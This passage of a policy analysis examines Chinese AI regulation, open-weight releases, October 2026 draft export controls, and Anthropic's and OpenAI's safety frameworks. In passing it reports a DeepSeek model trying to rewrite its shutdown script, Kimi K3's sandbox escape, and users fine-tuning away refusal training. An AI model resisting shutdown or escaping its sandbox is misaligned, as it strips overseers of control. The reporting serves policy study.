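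For now, the framework is mainly evidence of what the people who write China's AI standards worry about. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. Such work can also give an early idea of later standards and regulations.

### The planned AI law

A comprehensive AI law could cover laboratories directly, and officials have recently spoken about one with more urgency. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced that the country would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he also promised faster work on laws about data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and spoke of safety standards and ethical norms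 covering AI's whole life cycle.

Wang applied the phrase "whole life cycle", which would naturally include research and internal use, to standards and norms, not to the law itself. Those standards and norms may be voluntary. A recommended standard for training runs would leave laboratories in roughly the same position as Framework 3.0 does now.

Caixin's report gives no draft text or date for the law, and earlier promises suggest it may take time. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law. Two years later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* concluded from the legislative plans of the time that there was no rush to pass one. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation that year. The November announcement goes further because it refers to accelerating the legislation itself. It is too early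 to know whether the law will apply to a model before anyone offers it as a service.

### Did the scholars' model law cover research?

Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft model AI law in August 2023, the month the Interim Measures took effect. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI explains that the draft proposed a "negative list" for AI research, development and provision. Anyone who wanted to develop or release something on the list would have needed a government permit first.

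The model law would have been a large change because it would have let the government refuse permission before development started, whether or not the developer planned to release the model. Under the present ethics measures, a developer's own committee makes the final decision, even after an expert review.

The number of laboratories this would have affected depends on what the government put on the list, which the draft did not settle. Zhou found the draft unclear about how officials would draw up the list and how the list would relate to ethics reviews. A short list might have left nearly all AI research unaffected, while one that included every large general-purpose model would have given officials a veto over the country's most advanced work.

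The draft also included duties for foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large amounts of data. An independent body, made up of mostly outsiders, would have published a yearly social responsibility report on each model. Other articles called for human control over AI, including when it operates autonomously.

The model law has no legal force and is meant only as a reference for legislators. Such drafts sometimes influence official ones and sometimes have no effect. A team of scholars wrote a personal information law in 2005, for example, but China did not enact one until 2021, and little of the scholars' text survived in it. Scholars are still making proposals on AI. Caixin links to an article about a draft from Zhejiang University in October 2026, and the archive page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also lists expert drafts among that month's topics. The permit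 list is therefore one option that Chinese scholars have considered rather than a forecast of what the law will be.

### What must a developer report today?

Suppose a company in Hangzhou finishes a model that is much better at breaking into computer systems than anything it has released. The company doesn't offer the model to anyone outside, but three hundred of its engineers use it to write code and run experiments, including some for the model's successor.

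The company should have put the project through its own ethics review. If the project is on the list for expert review, the company must also apply to the local authorities. That application is the main way the present rules would bring such a model to the government's attention, but it depends on the company deciding that its model can mobilise opinion or is a highly autonomous system for a risky setting. Neither category covers skill at hacking, which is the most dangerous thing about this model.

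If the model caused a security incident, for example by breaking into another company's network, the Cybersecurity Law's general duty to report incidents could apply. The report would cover what happened to the network. If the company's monitoring stopped the attempt in time, there might be no incident to report, even though a regulator could learn a lot about the model from the attempt.

Beyond that, none of the instruments in the table clearly requires the company to tell the CAC or MIIT that the model exists, how much computing power was used to train it, how it performed in tests for dangerous capabilities, or that it is now helping to build its successor. The company may choose to share all this, and officials who hear of the model may ask about it. If the company later opens a chatbot to the public using a weaker model, it will have to file that model, but the stronger one will stay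 outside the filing system.

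## What applies when a Chinese developer releases model weights?

A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights and does nothing else is probably not a provider under the Interim Measures. If so, the Measures do not require it to file the model, and they do not make it responsible for what the model produces on other people's machines. If another company uses a downloaded copy to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, that company becomes the provider.

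### Is publishing weights a service?

The measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide content to the public, but model weights produce no content until someone runs them and sends requests. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a study of China's open-weight developers, points out that anyone can run a model outside the developer's app or API once its weights are released. The developer sees neither the requests nor the answers, so it would be odd to say it serves these users.

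The duties in the measures fit this reading, because a company that has only published a model's weights cannot stop illegal output or correct the model on other people's computers.

A regulator could argue the opposite, because Article 22 includes those who provide a service through an API "or similar means", and a download link open to everyone might count as a similar means. This argument is weakened by the regulators' removal of the word "develop" from the draft. The rules on deep synthesis could also apply, since they place duties on companies that give a provider technical support, but it is doubtful that a developer "supports" a stranger who downloads its files without any contract or contact.

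The measures clearly do not cover a laboratory that keeps its model to itself. They probably do not cover published weights either, and the authorities' behaviour so far supports that reading. Meinhardt and colleagues report that more than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models openly. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories said at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. If the CAC regarded every upload as an unfiled public service, it would probably have told these companies.

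### Who is responsible for a hosted copy?

Suppose a company in Chengdu (the host) downloads a model published by another Chinese company (the developer) and uses it to run a homework helper that anyone in mainland China can use. If the developer is not a provider, the duties are allocated as follows.

| Duty | Who has it? |
|---|---|
| Taking responsibility for what the service generates | The host |
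| Labelling synthetic images and video, and handling complaints | The host |
| Filing, if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people | The host |
| Stopping illegal output and correcting the model | The host, for its own copy |
| Using lawful data in the original training | Probably nobody under the measures |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights | Nobody under the measures |
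| Getting a correction to everyone who has a copy | Nobody |

The training data gap exists because the host did not do the original training and the developer did not provide the service. China's general laws on data and copyright still apply to the developer. A host that trains the model further on its own data is responsible for that data.

If the host has to file, it also needs the training data, because the national standard requires assessors to check at least 4,000 items of it by hand. A host that has only downloaded the weights does not have that data. It is easier to choose a model that its developer has already filed and register the new product instead. It is unclear whether a company qualifies for registration if it runs its own copy instead of calling the developer's API, and its claim to rely on the developer's filing gets weaker the more it changes the weights.

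Many who download a model never become providers, because they use it only inside their own company or at home. Hardware requirements limit the number of such users for the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). A model this size is far beyond a home computer, so its user is likely to be a company with servers or a customer renting them. Regulators can find such a company if it is in China, but smaller models are much harder to track.

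A developer could fill part of the gap by publishing its weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Chinese developers have mostly loosened their licences instead. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Alibaba restricted some of its 2024 models to research and DeepSeek's V3 licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. The more capable models both companies released in 2025 came with standard open-source licences that allow almost any use, modification and redistribution.

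### What can a developer still fix after release?

A developer that finds a fault in published weights can upload a corrected file and ask people to switch, but copies already downloaded keep working. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 policy paper on open-weight models, describes released models as impossible to contain.

Releasing the weights also weakens the safeguards against misuse. A hosted chatbot usually has filters that check requests and answers, and the company can close the account of anyone who misuses it. Neither protection comes with the weights. The released model may still refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but a user can weaken that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples in which it complies.

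In late November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the provider's guardrails and has to build their own.

TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0's list of risks that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no one can apply a fix to all copies. In the same paragraph, it also criticises closed models because outsiders find their safety rules hard to audit and users cannot adjust them. Moonshot makes the related argument that publishing weights lets more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

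Despite these benefits, a bad release remains hard to undo. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3, says the growing hacking ability of open models poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What do Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 ask for?

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies Framework 2.0, from September 2025, as the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights. The framework describes two main dangers: a defect in a published model can spread to everything people build on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious models if they start from a good open one. It proposes strengthening assessments of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan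 and Singer call this unsatisfying, which seems fair because the framework does not specify who should do the assessments or what should happen if the results are bad.

Framework 3.0 goes further. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer describes the framework as strengthening the security of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain. It also sets red lines (prohibited conduct) for people who download and use open models, so it at least addresses those who can remove the safeguards.

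Both frameworks are guidance, so officials can punish someone for crossing a red line only if a law forbids the same conduct. Laws often forbid the worst conduct. For example, breaking into a computer system is a crime in China whether or not the intruder used an AI model. But a developer that publishes a dangerous model without testing it, or a user who strips out its safeguards and uploads the result, may have broken no law.

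Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance of this kind into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. They point out that TC260 began recruiting drafters for a formal standard on grading AI risks ten days after releasing Framework 2.0. But a standard would need a procedure through which it could be applied to open weights, and uploading a model requires nothing like filing.

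### Does filing a chatbot constrain the published weights?

Many Chinese developers run a public chatbot, which they nearly always have to file with the regulator, and also publish the weights of the model behind it. In a sense, the published model has been through regulatory review, because the filing assessment tests the model's answers before any filters are applied. To pass, a developer has to train acceptable behaviour into the model itself, and that behaviour carries over if it publishes the same weights.

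A filing has a much weaker legal effect on released weights, because it covers a service and nothing in the measures requires a developer to publish the same weights it filed. The developer could publish a version with less safety training, or publish the weights before the filing is complete. If officials later order it to correct the chatbot, the order does not cover copies that others have downloaded. Anyone who fine-tunes a copy can also undo the behaviour that the assessors tested.

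Commercial interest probably does more than the law to keep a developer's published weights close to the version it filed. Chinese companies building public products have good reason to prefer a filed model, so a developer that wants their business benefits from keeping the two versions similar. The developer's incentive disappears if its customers are mostly abroad or want the model only for internal use.

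Even if the two versions are identical, officials may not have measured how well the model can break into computers, because the filing standard includes no test for that.

### Did a rule require Moonshot to limit Kimi's hacking ability?

Moonshot did measure this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company released the model in its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode confirmed on 5 November, in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), that the weights were available on Hugging Face.

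During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributed this partly to security material in the general training data and partly to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

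Moonshot then compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

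The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model anyone can now download is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Someone with enough computing power could also try to train the missing skills back in.

No rule in force appears to have required even this much. The Interim Measures and the filing standard do not cover hacking ability, and the ethics measures set no threshold for it. The Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying tools made specifically for breaking into networks, but a general-purpose model is not such a tool. The closest official advice is in Framework 2.0, which suggests excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This is the same technique, but the advice is voluntary and concerns different dangers.

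Moonshot said it limited the model's hacking ability because it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). Baptista also mentions China's draft export controls, which cover some AI hacking tools. The government proposed them only a week before the launch, when they were still open for comment and the training must have been largely finished. Moonshot may have expected them, since the press had reported in July that Beijing was considering restrictions on advanced models. It had also drawn criticism for Kimi K3's sandbox escape in August. Outside pressure may well have influenced Moonshot, but no law required the cuts, so a competitor could legally have released a model without them.

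Moonshot's principle is also relative to other models. The company argues that K3.1 Pro is acceptable because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the released Kimi scored lower than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash (85.7%), but would have scored higher without the cuts.

DeepSeek adopted a similar approach in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the company now requires separate internal approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, a distinction that the Interim Measures do not make. To decide whether to publish the weights, it will compare each model with the strongest one already available for download and with the leading closed models. The policy also refers to red lines that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory drew up, which may set a firmer limit. Without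 such a limit, the acceptable level of danger can rise with every release, because each newly published model becomes part of the standard for the next.

In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent. Framework 3.0 and the draft export controls have appeared since, but a developer still needs no permission to publish a model for use inside China.

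## Do Chinese rules follow a model abroad?

The Interim Measures apply only to the mainland market, so a Chinese company that serves only foreign users has no duty under them to file its model, label its output or handle complaints. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would cover some AI technology sent abroad. These controls concern who receives the technology, so a company could apparently comply without testing whether its model is dangerous.

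### Serving foreign users

Under Article 2, a firm in Hangzhou could run one chatbot, filed with the CAC, for users in China and another for users in Brazil from the same building. The chatbot for Brazil could use a stronger model that the CAC has never seen, or the same model with fewer filters. China's general data and network security laws would still apply to the firm's servers in China.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has offered different models at home and abroad. Forbes reported in early 2024 that Cici, a ByteDance chatbot for foreign markets, ran on OpenAI's GPT models, whereas Doubao, its chatbot for China, runs on ByteDance's own. DeepSeek's app, by contrast, refused in early 2025 to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown even with users in Europe and America, although no Chinese rule on generative AI services required it to refuse abroad. One version is cheaper to run than two,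 so foreign users may get Chinese content controls simply because the company left them in place.

Anyone can detect a political refusal by asking a politically sensitive question. It is much harder to find out whether an overseas version gives more help with a cyberattack than the domestic one, and there is little public evidence on this. A filing number would not show it, since the filing standard has no test for it. Under the territorial limit, foreign users mainly lose the protection of the provider's other duties. If a chatbot harms somebody in São Paulo, the measures do not require the company to correct the model and do not let the CAC order a correction.

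### What would the October draft control?

China's export catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

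The numerical tests are in an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for a Chinese news magazine, sets them out in detail. The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOPs;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability at a "globally leading level (ranked in the top 10)".

A model can meet the draft's size condition while falling well below its compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6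 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOPs. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the draft would still restrict the model because of its size.

The ranking condition could catch a small but very good model, but it is also the hardest condition to apply. The rankings would concern performance, use or efficiency, but the draft does not identify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). A model could also leave the restricted class because competitors' better models pushed it out of the top ten.

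According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

Regardless of a model's size or rank, the ministries would prohibit its export if it was trained on China's "core data", the most closely guarded class in Chinese data law, and restrict its export if it was trained on "important data", the class below it. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, confirms that both rules apply to models of any size.

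For agents, 荣 lists separate thresholds for planning, teamwork and tool use, and meeting any one is enough. Planning technology qualifies if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. The teamwork threshold is 60 agents working at once, and the tool threshold is 200 third-party tools, each with further conditions on accuracy or speed. 荣 expects that the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could all qualify. An agent that performs at a high level and is meant mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure would move from the restricted list to the prohibited one.

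Two items deal directly with hacking. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. It is not obvious whether either item covers a general-purpose model that is good at these tasks. If the prohibition did apply to such a model, its developer could not get a licence to publish the weights.

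### Which ways of going abroad count as exports?

On the day of the announcement, a commerce ministry spokesperson answered questions about the draft. The Q&A centres on whether restricted technology moves out of China. When a foreigner uses a model through an API, the model stays in China, but a foreign bank that has the model installed in its own data centre receives the technology itself.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
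|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software subscription | Not an export of the model technology |
| As a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of the model technology |
| Installed on a customer's servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| Installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Run on servers rented from a foreign company | Unclear |
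| As a new open-weight release | Export with an automatic licence |
| As technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The row on rented servers matters a lot in practice. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes. A developer that wants to give European customers a fast API may well rent servers in Europe and copy its model weights onto them. Copying the weights there may be an export, even though selling API access is not.

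Technology counts as already public if it has come out through an open-source release, an academic paper or something similar. A new model is not yet public when it is released, so publishing it is still an export. The ministry promises to make licensing nearly automatic, so a company can release the technology almost as soon as it reports it. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes past open releases, which the controls would not cover, from future ones, which could get automatic licences.

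This makes it easier for the developer of a restricted model to publish the weights than to sell a private installation to one customer. A company that wants to install an unpublished model for a hospital group in Jakarta would have to apply for a licence, and the ministries could refuse. If it published the same weights, it should get its licence automatically, and anyone, including the hospital group, could then use them without a licence. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, and 荣 points out that it therefore could not rely on the exemption for public technology, although the draft would still let it sell access to the model through an API.

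This seems backwards if the purpose is to prevent misuse, because a known customer under contract is easier to supervise than an unlimited number of strangers. It makes more sense as support for China's open-source developers, which the ministry lists as one of its two main considerations in the AI part of the draft. Through an automatic licence, the government would at least learn of a release in advance. The ministry also describes the quick procedure as only "basically" immediate, which may give officials some room to delay a release that worries them.

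### What companies already have to do

The public could comment on the draft changes to the catalogue until 15 November 2026, and the ministries had not published a final version by early December. It may take a while, as the two previous revisions did. The December 2022 draft became final a year later, and the January 2025 draft became final that July.

A separate duty to register has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting any technology listed in the annex, a company must register on the commerce ministry's website if it is

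- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for example by selling intellectual property;
- licensing technology from China for use abroad;
- coming under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
- in any other situation for which the ministry requires registration by notice.

The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The announcement sets no penalty for failing to register and gives no grounds for the ministry to reject a registration. As worded, it only requires companies to register exports, even of technologies the ministries plan to prohibit, because the prohibition is not yet in force. Other laws may already forbid some of those exports.

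DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first companies publicly reported to have registered. 玉渊谭天 reported on 22 October that both had completed the procedure, published technology openly and licensed it for use abroad. All this happened within six days of the announcement. The commentary does not name the models or describe any examination of them, and such a quick procedure probably included little testing by officials.

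*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article reposted by ChinaTechNews, calls the result a "new approval" and notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. "Approval" is too strong, since the announcement requires companies to register but does not mention approval.

Moonshot probably had to go through the same procedure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but there is no public confirmation that it did. It published the model's weights on 4 November, almost three weeks after the duty took effect, and at 2.8 trillion parameters the model is well over the size threshold. Publishing weights under a licence that people abroad can use looks like licensing technology for use abroad, and DeepSeek and MiniMax evidently thought it wise to register before doing so. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that Moonshot did not register, because the announcement does not provide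 for a public list of registrants and the news about the other two companies came from a single commentary. If Moonshot did register, the procedure did not delay the release, since the weights appeared by the date it had promised.

### How the draft came about

The government had considered going further. Officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 on restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported in July that the talks also covered models the companies had not yet released, and repeated this in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne,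 2026).

The October draft is closer to the mild end of that range, and companies seem to have had some influence on it. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that officials kept adjusting the AI items as the industry changed, and that many of the companies' concerns and suggestions made it into the published text. The lawyers still wanted clearer operating instructions.

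A dispute over the AI agent Manus probably explains why a change of ownership counts as an export. According to 荣, the company behind Manus developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus announced it would remain independent. The authorities had to use a foreign investment review and act after the parties had agreed on a sale. Under the registration duty, a company with listed technology would have to notify the ministry before a foreign buyer took control.

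### Is the aim safety or control of technology?

The commerce ministry gives safety as a reason for the AI items. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-driven malicious code against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the ministry also calls the revision routine, denies that it targets any country, and promises that "the vast majority" of AI technologies will remain freely exportable.

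Others see a plan to protect an industry. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. Reuters describes the draft as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. 荣, who is sympathetic to the controls, reads them similarly, presenting the listed technologies as core national assets and the list as a bargaining chip in international talks on AI governance.

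The draft probably reflects both a concern about misuse and a wish to protect valuable technology, but most of it fits the second motive better. The items on malicious code and software flaws are about misuse. Those on chip design, computing clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators and models ranked in the world's top ten are more about the value of the technology. The exclusion of APIs fits either motive, because it lets companies keep earning money abroad but also favours the form of access that developers can still police. The automatic licences for open releases are harder to explain as a measure against misuse.

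### Does an export licence test for harm?

The announcement does not require a safety test. Companies must register the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology, its intended use, and the value of the export. They do not have to report whether they tested the model for dangerous capabilities or how it performed. The intended use is the item most relevant to safety, but a truthful answer such as "customer service" does not show what else the model can do.

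Under measures the two ministries issued in 2009, officials reviewing a licence application for restricted technology consider whether the export endangers national security and whether it suits China's policies on trade, industry and technology. An official who thinks a model could help somebody attack Chinese networks could object on national security grounds. But the measures do not require reviewers to consider whether the model might give a teenager in Nairobi dangerous medical advice, or help someone there make a weapon.

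The controls would also leave out most foreign users. The draft does not cover people who use a Chinese model through an app or website, however capable the model is, or businesses that build products on its API. Open models would get an export licence automatically, before anyone abroad downloads them. The full procedure would apply mainly to customers that want a restricted, unpublished model on servers abroad.

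玉渊谭天 argues that safety does not have to depend on the developer. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so once the weights are public, universities and governments anywhere can look for faults. This is a fair argument for openness, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Kimi K3 in this way. But testers get the weights when everyone else does, so their warnings come too late to stop a release, and no one is required to run the tests.

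The draft could still be useful for safety later. A developer that has never opened a public service in China has nothing to file with the CAC, but it would have to deal with the commerce ministry before exporting a restricted model. The ministries could require it to submit test results for dangerous capabilities without creating a new procedure. They would then have to decide whether to keep automatic licences for open releases, since automatic approval leaves officials no time to read the results.

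### When the host country acts

For now, foreign users depend mostly on their own governments. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in Europe, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it which personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored the data in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

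EU data protection law covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, much as the Chinese measures cover foreign services offered to the mainland public. The Garante could therefore act even though the companies denied having any business in Italy. But its order was about personal data, so it would not have applied to a chatbot that handled data lawfully but gave detailed help with a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act addresses some such dangers.

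The order also did not affect DeepSeek's published weights. An Italian company that runs a downloaded copy on its own servers sends no user data to DeepSeek and is itself responsible under Italian law for how it handles that data.

Trivium China, a research firm, describes a Chinese government plan to reduce the fines and blocks that the country's technology companies keep facing overseas, partly by getting them to obey foreign laws. The plan puts AI laboratories in the same category as online shops and cybersecurity firms, and one of the cases behind it is a €550 million EU fine for the shopping site AliExpress. If the plan works, a Chinese company will run its chatbot under stricter rules in Italy than in a country with no AI or data protection law.

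## What do developers' own safety frameworks cover?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI generally apply across national borders, so a customer in São Paulo uses a model that went through the same assessment as one in San Francisco. But each framework covers only a short list of dangers, the company decides which models need a close look, and internal use generally gets less scrutiny than a public release.

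### Which models does Anthropic assess?

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, relies on Risk Reports that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. A report covers every model the company has deployed publicly by a cut-off date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, an AI system working against its developers' intentions where it could do great damage) or from automated research. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this test.

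The test for internal models leaves out chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had an internal model that was far better than its predecessors at designing pathogens but no better at research or sabotage, the test would not require a report on it. Such a model may be unlikely, but the company's staff could use it.

When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two relevant kinds than any model it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may already be in use by then.

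In practice, Anthropic has gone further than this. Its August 2026 report disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Before using the model widely in-house, Anthropic formally reviewed it and tried it out in places with better controls, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026). He welcomes the review but notes that it was much shorter than a pre-release review and relied mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions of the model. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements.

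So the framework, unlike China's service rules, covers some models that the public never sees. But the public learned about Model 2 from a report on a model already in heavy use, and Anthropic had not run the full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. System cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, call the two for weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

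| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| CB-1: significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain filters against dangerous use, limit exemptions to trusted users, and protect the weights from theft |
| CB-2: replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to such weapons |
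| Having enough access and ability to carry out sabotage with lasting consequences | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring, and the level of risk |
| Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test alignment and safeguards, and obtain outside review of Risk Reports |

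Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop training or release, though it once came closer to doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version included a promise to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

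Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The current text requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a model that crosses the research threshold. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

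Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and did so on 30 November 2026, when it halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from using new models internally or giving them to selected customers.

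### What does OpenAI's framework cover?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The company tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

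To get onto OpenAI's list, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring measurability makes the framework easier to apply, but it can exclude a serious danger because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some less developed concerns in separate "Research Categories", which do not have the same thresholds.

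The framework also addresses internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, praises it for giving prominence to misaligned models inside the company, where the previous version had one sentence on alignment. It also criticises the sections on safeguards because they mostly do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A company can therefore keep such a commitment with rather thin evidence.

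In August 2026 the framework led OpenAI to slow the release of a model, Astra. After tests of the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity.

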